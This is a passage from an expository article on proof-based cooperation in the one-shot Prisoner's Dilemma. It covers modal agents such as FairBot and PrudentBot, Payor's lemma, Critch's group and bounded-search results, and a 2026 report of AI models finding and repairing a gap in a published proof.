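The second test needs a stronger theory than the first because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects in that case because its search for a proof fails, and FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. So "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If both of PrudentBot's tests used PA, it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, because its own defection against DefectBot also results from a failed search.

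With the test in PA+1, the second half of PrudentBot's condition is provable whether X is FairBot or PrudentBot. Only the first half remains, so the match reduces to the same two implications as before. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore cooperate with each other, and so do two PrudentBots.

LaVictoire and colleagues note that if PrudentBot runs its second test in a much higher PA+n instead of PA+1, it can cooperate with more agents and is no less safe, since the first test still protects against exploitation. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent X for which this matters. X cooperates with Y exactly when □□Y(X), that is, when PA proves that PA proves that Y cooperates with X. X is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But X(DB) is equivalent to □□⊥, so proving that X defects against DefectBot means proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1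 cannot do. PrudentBot therefore defects against X, and X defects in return. A version of PrudentBot with its second test in PA+2 would cooperate with X.

The choice of DefectBot for the test has also drawn criticism. In a discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post about another way to define FairBot, one commenter calls it "a little hacked", because what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate with *you* if you defected. The test is only a proxy for this. Imagine an agent that behaves like FairBot except that it recognises DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with it. PrudentBot defects against this agent, and both get 1, although the agent would have returned PrudentBot's cooperation. Testing directly how the opponent would respond to your defection is difficult, however. One proposed alternative is an agent that checks what its opponent would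 do given a proof that the agent defects. To prove that even FairBot would then defect, one must again assume that no contradiction is provable.

### Modal agents and their outcomes

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a general class. An agent X is a *modal agent* if PA proves, for every opponent Z,

> X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where φ is modalized in every letter, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents. So X's move depends on what PA can prove about two things, how the opponent treats X and how it treats certain fixed third parties. The third parties must be simpler to prevent a regress in which X consults Y and Y consults X. Each agent accordingly has a *rank*. An agent that consults no third party has rank 0, and any other agent must have a higher rank than all the agents it consults. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot consults DefectBot, so it has rank 1.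 (This has nothing to do with the rank of a world in a model, which will be called its world rank from here on.)

An agent may also refer to proofs about its own move, as Slepnev's first program does, or to proofs about how the third parties treat the opponent. The fixed point theorem eliminates these references, as it did for that program, and leaves a formula that fits the definition.

A match between any two modal agents X and Y has exactly one outcome. Their definitions express X(Y) in terms of Y(X) and Y's moves against the agents that X consults, and Y(X) in terms of X(Y) and X's moves against the agents that Y consults. Each of those extra matches involves an agent of lower rank, so we can handle them first, and the process stops after finitely many steps. This leaves a finite system of equations of the kind solved in the previous section, so PA proves that each agent's move is equivalent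 to its value in the system's unique solution. Two programs with the same formula therefore get the same results against any modal agent, however else their code differs.

We can now calculate the matches by world rank. C means the sentence "the first agent cooperates with the second" is true at that rank, and D means it is false.

| First agent against second | Equivalent sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
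|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
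| CooperateBot against anyone | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot against anyone | ⊥ | D | D | D | D |

The actual move is the one on which a row settles, and the slowest row to settle is PrudentBot against CooperateBot. The first half of PrudentBot's condition holds trivially. The second half becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥ and so settles only at world rank 2. This formula states that PA proves its own inconsistency, or equivalently that PA+1 is inconsistent. If PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot would cooperate. In fact PrudentBot defects, and the weakest theory in the tower that can prove this is PA+2.

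The values in every row eventually stop changing, so for any two modal agents there is some n for which PA+n proves what each of them does. One can find out what they do without searching for that proof, by calculating upwards until the values stop changing. Barasz and Herreshoff's program uses the same kind of model.

Suppose each of these four agents plays one match with Howard's payoffs against every agent in the table, including a copy of itself. PrudentBot gets 8 in total, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. PrudentBot scores more than FairBot only because it gets 3 against CooperateBot.

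### What a modal agent can and cannot respond to

Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. A modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, however their source code is written. Its formula depends only on the opponent's moves against certain agents, so if PA proves that two opponents make the same moves against those agents, it also proves that the formula gives the same result for both. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with its own text but defects against a copy with extra spaces.

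PrudentBot achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. No agent of rank 0, which makes no use of third parties, can do both.

To see why, let X be an agent of rank 0, so that its move is given by a formula φ applied to the opponent's move against X. X's move is φ(⊤) against CooperateBot and φ(FB(X)) against FairBot, where FB(X) is equivalent to □X(FB). FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. But then PA also proves □X(FB), so FB(X) is provably equivalent to ⊤. φ must therefore give the same result against both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot too. X cannot distinguish FairBot's cooperation, which requires a proof that X cooperates, from CooperateBot's, which is unconditional. PrudentBot can, because it also considers the opponent's move against another agent.

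FairBot is close to being the only sensible agent of rank 0. *Is there only one FairBot?* examines the rank 0 agents whose formulas contain no box inside another box. Up to equivalence, only four of them are unexploitable, with the conditions ⊥, □⊥, □q and □q ∧ ¬□⊥, where q is the opponent's cooperation. Of these, only □q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself. The last is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent. This condition is true for the ordinary numbers, but it makes the agent defect at world rank 0. When the agent plays a copy of itself, □q is therefore false at every higher rank, and both defect at every rank. Formulas with nested boxes allow other possibilities, such as the agent above that uses □□.

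### Is there a best modal agent?

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but no program can be the best against all possible opponents. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, and almost any other program does better against that opponent. Such an opponent could be considered unfair because it reacts to the text of X, but the problem also occurs in three forms among modal agents, which cannot react to text.

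Barasz and colleagues describe an agent called TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. An agent must therefore let DefectBot exploit it to get TrollBot's cooperation, so no agent can do well against both. Adding such opponents can change who wins a tournament. If five TrollBots join the four agents above, CooperateBot gets 2 points from each of them, while FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot get only 1. CooperateBot then moves from last place to first with 14 points, against 13 for PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against some third modal agent, someone can design a fourth that checks for this difference and rewards whichever of the two the designer chooses. A definition of "best" therefore cannot require an agent to do at least as well as every other agent against every opponent.

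Barasz and colleagues say that nobody trying to win would write a TrollBot, so one might ask only that an agent make the right decision against each opponent, even if some opponents punish it for what it does elsewhere. Even this is too much to ask of a modal agent, because of JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates *with FairBot*. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two are behaviourally equivalent, but JustBot has a fixed reference to FairBot's code where FairBot refers to itself, and this makes JustBot exploitable. A program that recognises FairBot's text, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else will get 3 from JustBot. The right decisions are therefore to cooperate with FairBot and to defect against JustBot, whose cooperation does not depend on how one treats JustBot. No modal agent can do both, because modal agents treat behaviourally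 equivalent opponents alike, however they are written. This is why differently written FairBots can cooperate, and also why no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Whether an agent is exploitable therefore depends both on how it behaves and on whether its opponents can distinguish it from other agents that behave the same way.

The remaining obstacle is that a given modal agent looks only a certain distance up the tower of theories. WaitFairBot (WFB) exploits this. For each number K there is a version with the rule

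> WFB(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB)).

The second half requires a proof in PA+K that the opponent cooperates. The first half is the statement that PA+K is consistent. This statement is true of the ordinary numbers, so it never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating once the proof exists. But it is false at every world rank from 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects at those ranks, exactly as DefectBot does.

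Take any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot, and suppose it settles on defection at world rank n. If K is at least n, then X defects against WaitFairBot at world rank K, because WaitFairBot has defected at every lower rank, just as DefectBot would. This makes the second half of WaitFairBot's rule false at every higher rank, so WaitFairBot never cooperates and X keeps defecting. Both get 1, though WaitFairBot would have cooperated with CooperateBot. An agent that cooperates through world rank K + 1 before settling on a move can get this WaitFairBot to cooperate and still eventually defect against DefectBot, but a WaitFairBot with a large enough K defeats that agent too.

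A commenter on the work of Barasz and colleagues worried that in practice this means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. The reply was that an opponent can use strong theories without being opaque. It might look for proofs in weak theories first, act at once on any it finds, and try stronger theories only if it finds none. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with one such agent because they can establish how it acts toward them without considering all the stronger theories it could use. Agents therefore lose out if they "refuse to let you figure out" how they will respond to you in particular.

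These obstacles don't rule out a useful notion of a best modal agent, and Barasz and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest that allowing quantifiers over agents might remove the obstacles, though proofs would be harder and new obstacles might appear. For the original problem, with plenty of computing power available, they think a version of PrudentBot with a finite proof search would be a reasonable submission.

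### Games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma

For games with more than two moves, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives each agent one formula per action, describing when the agent takes that action, and requires GL to prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. Every match still has exactly one outcome, but this does not guarantee that players choosing such agents ever reach an equilibrium.

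In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game's equilibrium, both players toss their coins, and each wins with probability one half. If each player instead submits a modal agent, the game has no equilibrium, even if the players may choose their agents at random.

The proof relies on the fact that a modal agent's move eventually stops changing as world rank increases, whatever its opponent does at each rank. PerseveranceBot is a player that, at each world rank, makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move one rank lower. Once the opponent's move stops changing, PerseveranceBot beats it at every later rank. PerseveranceBot is not itself a modal agent, because it never stops updating its move in response to its opponent's. But against any finite list of modal agents, there is a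 rank by which the moves in all the matches have stopped changing, and a version of PerseveranceBot that stops updating at that rank is a modal agent. So for every finite list of modal agents, some modal agent on the other side beats all of them.

Now suppose player 1 chooses an agent at random. There are only countably many modal agents, so some finite list contains player 1's choice with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Player 2 can submit an agent that beats everything on that list, and so win at least 99 per cent of the time. The same argument works for any probability below 1, and with the players swapped. In an equilibrium, neither player could improve, so both would have to win with a probability of 1, which is impossible.

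Modal agents are deterministic. Players can randomise over which agent to submit, but the agents cannot randomise once play begins. The post therefore defines agents that choose between finitely many lotteries, based on what they can prove about the probabilities of other players' moves. With these agents every finite game has an equilibrium, but this result is rather weak, because each player can submit an agent that plays its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game and ignores the opponent's code. A harder requirement is an equilibrium where no other set of strategies would make every player better off. FairBot against PrudentBot meets this requirement in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

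It can fail in a variant where the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is so high that both players would prefer an even chance of exploiting or being exploited to certain mutual cooperation. The players can randomise over deterministic modal agents so that one always exploits the other and chance decides which. The post constructs an equilibrium of this kind and proves that any such equilibrium must use agents of unboundedly high rank. In any equilibrium where the ranks are bounded, neither player's average payoff exceeds the payoff from mutual cooperation. The author had hoped that modal agents would either coordinate well in general or clearly fail outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, and was unsure how to interpret this result.

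With three or more players, coalitions cause problems that reading each other's code doesn't solve. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and any division that two of them propose takes effect. Whatever the three do, some pair would gain by agreeing to split the third pirate's share. The same is true if the pirates submit modal agents instead of proposals. A commenter on the post considered modal agents "increasingly deprecated" as a tool for decision theory, partly because of such results, and preferred methods that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences.

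### How far the authors take their results

LaVictoire and colleagues write that their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their model assumes that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, so no opponent can show one program and run another. The agents can also consult an oracle that determines whether a proof exists. Versions with a finite search are possible, but they might need intractably long computations. More realistic agents would probably have varying degrees of confidence about each other's code and its consequences, and the results would extend to them only to the extent that deduction remained an important part of their reasoning.

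LaVictoire and colleagues are equally cautious about applying the theorems to people and institutions. People sometimes read each other's intentions impressively well, but this only very slightly resembles having the other person's source code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model, but the researchers would not consider applying the theorems to them straightforward either. They claim that a decision procedure can reach cooperation by reasoning about an opponent it was not designed to recognise. This establishes that such a procedure is possible, but not that it is practical.

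## Payor's lemma and cooperation without Löb's theorem

FairBot and PrudentBot both rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate with their own kind. James Payor, who works on formal verification, explains on his website that he found this unsatisfying because the theorem seemed to him a poor model of how players choose, and because he was also studying notions of proof for which it fails. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas Payor's agent looks for a proof that its opponent would cooperate if the agent did. A short lemma shows that agents of this general kind cooperate with each other.

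### A six-line proof

For any sentence x, Payor's lemma states:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Löb's theorem also needed internal necessitation (□φ → □□φ) and a constructed sentence ψ, equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither. Critch and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that one could prove Löb's theorem without ψ, by constructing an entire proof that refers to itself. The lemma instead avoids ψ by starting from a sentence x that already has a suitable self-referential form.

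Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so x follows immediately from that theorem. Payor's assumption is therefore at least as strong as Löb's. In GL it is no stronger, because □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent. But this equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, as Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. Where the theorem fails, □(□x → x) may hold when □x does not, which makes Payor's assumption harder to meet than Löb's. The lemma, however, requires much less of the box. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), which concerns a probabilistic version discussed in a later section, notes that the original lemma holds in every normal modal logic. A normal modal logic is one that contains at least ordinary propositional reasoning, necessitation and distributivity.

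We can also prove the lemma with possible worlds. We will say that a world *sees* the worlds its boxes range over, rather than that those worlds lie below it, because some of the models below contain loops. Suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every world of a model but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world w where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w, a contradiction.

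This argument uses only worlds up to two steps ahead, and it works however the worlds are arranged. The corresponding argument for Löb's axiom depends on choosing a lowest world where a sentence fails, and there may be no such world if the worlds form a loop.

### A group that checks whether it can trust itself

Payor's lemma became known through Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, who used it to prove that a group of agents cooperates. Let A, B and C be the sentences stating that each of three agents cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". The agents may use different theories, provided that each theory extends PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three theories, and □ₑX for □₁X ∧ □₂X ∧ □₃X, which means that all three theories prove X. Critch assumes that PA proves the following about the agents:

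> □₁(□ₑE → E) → A
>
> □₂(□ₑE → E) → B
>
> □₃(□ₑE → E) → C

Together, the three left-hand sides are equivalent to □ₑ(□ₑE → E), and the right-hand sides are equivalent to E, so PA proves □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E as x and □ₑ as the box, so PA proves E. The same proof works for a group of any size.

The lemma applies because □ₑ obeys necessitation and distributivity. All three theories prove anything PA proves, and if all three prove X → Y and X, then all three prove Y. □ₑ need not describe provability in any single theory, but it does if each agent's theory adds only finitely many axioms to PA. That single theory is PA plus one axiom, which states that all of the first agent's additions hold, or all of the second's, or all of the third's. It proves a sentence exactly when all three agents' theories prove it.

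Critch describes the agents as checking that the group is trustworthy before they join it. A group is trustworthy if □ₑE → E, that is, if a proof that everyone cooperates would ensure that everyone does. In these terms, the six-line proof is as follows. If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. By assumption, its members cooperate if it is provably trustworthy. So they also cooperate if the group provably cooperates, which means that the group is trustworthy. This argument is itself a proof of trustworthiness, so the group is provably trustworthy and its members cooperate.

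Demski similarly reads □x as belief, □x → x as reliability and □(□x → x) as trust. One commenter on his post preferred to call □x → x "hope", because making a belief self-fulfilling is harmful if the thing believed is bad. The commenter compared Payor's condition to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do too. Signing is an easier decision than donating unconditionally, and the lemma guarantees that if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

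According to Critch, this proof of group cooperation takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem. The comparison favors the new method a little, since mathematicians can prove Löb's theorem once and then cite it. But the shorter proof could be useful for agents that must find a complete proof within a length limit.

### Payor's constructions

Critch's agents all have to work with the same sentence E, which requires knowing in advance who belongs to the group and what counts as cooperation. Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives several rules that are closer to his original idea. His first attempt for two players was

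> A ↔ □(A → B),

where A is the agent's own cooperation and B is the opponent's. Suppose the opponent is FairBot, which cooperates if □A. To prove A → B, one must first show that A implies □A, so that the agent never cooperates without a proof that it does. This is true, because the agent cooperates only when a boxed sentence holds and internal necessitation makes such sentences provable. But Payor thought it should not matter whether the agent could have cooperated for some other reason. He therefore put a box around the first A:

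> A ↔ □(□A → B).

The agent now cooperates if it can prove that its *provable* cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate. Against FairBot, □A → B holds by the opponent's definition, so □(□A → B) is provable by necessitation and the agent cooperates. Applying necessitation again gives □A, so FairBot cooperates too.

Two agents with Payor's rule also cooperate with each other. By line 2 of a proof like the one above, □A implies □(□B → A). Since □(□B → A) is the second agent's condition for cooperating, □A → B is provable. That makes the first agent cooperate, and the same argument with the names exchanged shows that the second does too. In the discussion of Critch's post, Payor described the idea as looking at what the opponent is thinking while assuming that, whenever the opponent checks whether you cooperate, the answer is yes. This assumption ends the regress after one step.

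In the same discussion, he proved that the agent is unexploitable if the theory is sound. Since the agent cooperates only when a boxed sentence holds, A implies □A and hence □□A. By distributivity, A also implies □□A → □B. So A implies □B, meaning the agent cooperates only if its opponent provably does.

For groups he has two rules. In the first, each member tries to prove that its own provable cooperation would make all the others cooperate. With three members, the first cooperates if □(□A → B ∧ C), and the other two have corresponding conditions. In the second, the members share a process or leader X and each cooperates if □X, where

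> X ↔ □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C).

The statement in the large brackets follows directly from the members' rules, so it is provable. X is therefore provable too, and everyone cooperates. Payor considered this the cleanest rule for a group, but warned that a group relying on one process can be manipulated if that process's checks are unreliable.

By the end of his post, Payor was less sure that he had avoided Löb's approach. A similar device proves Löb's theorem itself. Assume □A → A, and let X be a sentence equivalent to □(X → A). By distributivity, X implies □X → □A, and internal necessitation gives X → □X. So X implies □A, and therefore A. This proves X → A, which gives □(X → A), so X is true, and so is A. This argument still contains the auxiliary sentence from Löb's proof. If we write ψ for X → A, then X is equivalent to □ψ, so ψ is equivalent to □ψ → A. Payor later added that he thought his constructions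 were better founded than those based on Löb's theorem, although he had no good explanation why.

With ordinary provability, neither Payor's two-player rule nor Critch's produces new behaviour. Suppose both players use PA and an agent cooperates exactly when its condition holds. Write p for its cooperation and q for its opponent's. The two rules are

> Critch: p ↔ □(□(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q))
>
> Payor: p ↔ □(□p → q)

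We can solve both as before, by replacing p on the right with ⊤. Critch's becomes □(□q → q), which Löb's axiom makes equivalent to □q, and Payor's becomes □(□⊤ → q), which is also equivalent to □q. Both agents therefore behave like FairBot, though they are defined differently. They can behave differently from each other only if we change what the box means.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

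Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to provability predicates that satisfy all three derivability conditions. Rosser, while improving Gödel's first theorem, essentially introduced a predicate that fails at least one of them. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no number up to that one codes a proof of ¬φ. In other words, a search that goes through all proofs in order and stops at the first proof of φ or ¬φ would stop at a proof of φ.

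If the theory is consistent, a proof of φ never has a refutation before it, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. The two notions differ in what the theory can prove about them. Suppose the theory refutes φ, and let n be the code number of the refutation. The theory can prove that no number up to n codes a proof of φ. A proof with a larger number would not count, because the refutation comes first. The theory can therefore prove that φ is not Rosser-provable. When φ is ⊥, this means that the theory proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency in Rosser's sense.

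By the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem, at least one of distributivity and internal necessitation must then fail. Kurahashi (2018) reports in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* that which one fails depends on the predicate. Arai constructed one Rosser predicate that satisfies distributivity and another that satisfies internal necessitation, and for some predicates both fail. Payor's lemma needs distributivity, so it can be used only with Rosser predicates that satisfy that condition.

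Every Rosser predicate that satisfies distributivity obeys at least the modal logic KD, which has necessitation, distributivity and the axiom ¬□⊥. Kurahashi proved that KD is the exact logic of some of these predicates. His construction lists the theorems in their ordinary order unless a certain event happens, and PA proves that if this event happens, the theory is inconsistent. After the event, the list runs through every sentence, ordered so that the Rosser-provable ones never contradict each other and are closed under propositional reasoning. Since the theory is consistent, the event never happens and the list stays in its ordinary order. But the theory cannot prove this, so the part of the list after the event determines what the theory can prove about its own proofs.

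Löb's theorem fails for these predicates. If it held, the theory, which proves ¬□⊥, would also prove ⊥. Without the theorem, KD does not determine whether two FairBots cooperate. The question leads to Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, which both ⊤ and ⊥ solve in KD, so mutual defection is as consistent as mutual cooperation.

Payor's lemma still holds, because KD has everything its proof uses. Critch's groups therefore still cooperate. The corresponding equation is x ↔ □(□x → x), and ⊥ does not solve it. Substituting ⊥ for x makes the right-hand side □(□⊥ → ⊥), which KD proves, so ⊥ would have to be true as well.

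### Cooperating because agreement is impossible

A peculiarity of "if … then" rules out mutual defection here. The sentence □E → E is true whenever □E is false, so a group is trustworthy in Critch's sense if nobody can prove that it cooperates. A reader of his post asked whether an agent that could prove there was no such proof would cooperate anyway. It would, but according to the reply, this never happens with ordinary provability, because a consistent theory cannot prove any sentence unprovable. On this account, the construction works "perhaps just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

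A theory with a Rosser predicate can prove that some sentences are unprovable, so the second weirdness disappears and the first remains. We can derive from the definitions what happens when an agent with Critch's rule meets DefectBot. Let A say that the agent cooperates and B say that DefectBot cooperates, so that E is A ∧ B, and let □ be a Rosser predicate that obeys KD.

| Line | The theory proves | Reason |
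|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬E | DefectBot defects |
| 2 | □E → □⊥ | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | ¬□E | Line 2 and the axiom ¬□⊥ |
| 4 | □E → E | Line 3 |
| 5 | □(□E → E) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | A | The agent's rule and line 5 |

The agent cooperates and DefectBot defects, so with Howard's payoffs they get 0 and 3 respectively. The agent cooperates precisely because it can prove that the group will never cooperate. Every line of the table is true, and the theory may be sound.

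In GL the derivation stops at line 2, because GL does not prove ¬□⊥. □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, and therefore to □⊥, since the theory refutes E. So the agent defects, as FairBot does. Critch's agents rely on Löb's theorem to avoid exploitation, although they can cooperate without it. Whenever such an agent cooperates, the theory proves □E → E, so by Löb's theorem it also proves E, which includes the opponent's cooperation.

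Payor's two-player rule does not have this weakness. His proof that the agent is unexploitable used internal necessitation, which these Rosser predicates lack, but we can replace that proof with an argument from outside the theory. Suppose the agent cooperates. Then □(□A → B) is true, so the theory proves □A → B. By necessitation it also proves □(□A → B), and therefore A, by the agent's rule. Necessitation then gives □A, so the theory proves B. If the theory is sound, the opponent cooperates. This argument works for ordinary provability and for any Rosser predicate.

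Payor's agent must assume inside the box only that its own cooperation is provable, and this assumption is correct if the agent does cooperate. Critch's agent must assume there that *everyone's* cooperation is provable, which a single defector can make false.

Payor's rule is harder to extend to three players. His proof that all three cooperate assumes □C, shows that the first two players would then behave like a pair, and applies the two-player result to them. Using the assumption inside another box requires □□C, and deriving □□C from □C again requires internal necessitation.

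No other proof from the axioms of KD can avoid this, as a model with three worlds in a circle shows. World 1 sees only world 2, world 2 sees only world 3, and world 3 sees only world 1. The only defector is the second agent at world 1, the third at world 2 and the first at world 3. All three rules hold at every world. For example, the first agent defects at world 3 because at world 1 its cooperation counts as provable (it cooperates at world 2) but the second agent defects. Every world sees another, so this is a model of KD, and there is no world where all three cooperate. It is not a model of GL, which does not allow circles.

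The shared process X avoids both problems. The proof that its members cooperate used only necessitation and propositional reasoning, so it works in KD for a group of any size. The process is also safe if the theory is sound and each member cooperates only when □X holds. If a member cooperates, the theory proves X and therefore proves □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C). Because the theory is sound, that sentence is true, so the theory proves □X → A ∧ B ∧ C. It also proves □X by necessitation, and therefore proves that everyone cooperates. The drawback, as Payor noted, is that the whole group depends on a single process that every member must be able to check.

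## Cooperation when proof search is limited in length

FairBot as defined so far is not a real program, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) made it into a program that can run by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. This version, FairBotₖ, cooperates if one of those proofs shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

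Critch counts characters instead of lines because a three-line proof is of little use if its first line is too long for any computer to store. The sentence □ₖφ then means "some number codes a proof of φ with at most k characters". FairBotₖ is unexploitable if PA is sound, for the same reason as FairBot. (Against opponents that halt, consistency is enough, as the next section explains.)

Predicting what two copies of FairBotₖ do against each other is harder. A proof that one cooperates seems to require a proof that the other does, and so on forever, and an endless proof cannot fit in k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. At first, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that both programs would be better off.

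Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it is false for □ₖ. For any particular k and φ, one can decide □ₖφ by checking finitely many strings. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ. If none is, the check can be carried out in PA, so PA proves ¬□ₖφ. Either way, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, even when φ is ⊥, which PA does not prove if it is consistent.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch's solution is to treat k as a variable. PA proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ for each k separately, but it cannot prove in one go that this holds for all k, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. His theorem therefore assumes a single proof that covers every k:

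> Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose PA proves that for all k, □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on two lengths. The first is the length of the number k when written out, which is about lg k characters (lg is the logarithm to base 2) if the theory writes numbers in binary. (Standard PA instead writes 5 as five successor symbols followed by a zero.) The second is the length of a proof that another proof exists. If φ has a proof of n characters, PA can also prove that it has one, and Critch writes E(n) for the length this second proof may need. He requires f(k) to eventually exceed every multiple of E(c · lg k), for every constant c. He thought E(n) would be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed theorem prover. In that case,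 any function that eventually exceeds every multiple of lg k is enough, including f(k) = k, the one FairBotₖ needs.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. Let f(k) = k, suppose E(n) is proportional to n, and define two smaller length limits, s = (lg k)² and m = (lg k)³. Each line below holds for all sufficiently large k.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
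| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) | Diagonal lemma, in a version that covers all k with one proof |
| 2 | □ₙ(ψ(k) → (□ₛψ(k) → p(k))) | Line 1 applied to one value of k, so n is a multiple of lg k |
| 3 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k) | Internal necessitation, since E(s) is less than m |
| 4 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k) | Lines 2 and 3, since the combined proof has about s + m + n characters, which is less than k |
| 5 | □ₛψ(k) → p(k) | Line 4 and the assumption |
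| 6 | ψ(k) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | □ₛψ(k) | Line 6 applied to one value of k, which again costs a multiple of lg k, less than s |
| 8 | p(k) | Lines 5 and 7 |

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This follows from the program's code for every k at once, so PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k. By the theorem, two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever k is greater than k̂.

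One fixed proof covers every k above k̂, so the regress does not require a longer proof for each larger k. Applying the proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k characters. Doubling k doubles the proof length the search allows but makes k only one binary digit longer.

The two programs need not have the same code or the same limit. However, if writing down the opponent's limit takes more than k characters, FairBotₖ can't state the sentence it is supposed to prove. Critch therefore lets an agent add an allowance G(ℓ) to its limit, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. He calls an agent G-fair if PA proves that the agent cooperates whenever there is a proof within this extended limit that its opponent cooperates. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their limits are large enough. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of 7ℓ² would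 be enough.

Critch also uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither move affects the other, so on a causal view each could gain by defecting. But no program can defect against FairBot and receive its cooperation, so neither can get that gain.

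### The gap of 2026

Critch's bounded Löb theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Levine reports that in July 2026 an AI model called Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems for him in one night, and that he asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check them. While checking a problem about the theorem, Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair, which is now in Levine's Math for AI Safety repository as MAIS-P2. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July.

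Levine does not spell out the correction, but the missing condition is very probably that PA must *prove* that f grows fast enough. The 2016 version required only that this be true. Levine refers to "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". One function dominates another if it eventually exceeds it, and "internal" suggests that PA has to prove this. Line 4 of the proof also uses the stronger condition, because an inequality between lengths can be a step in a PA proof only if PA proves it.

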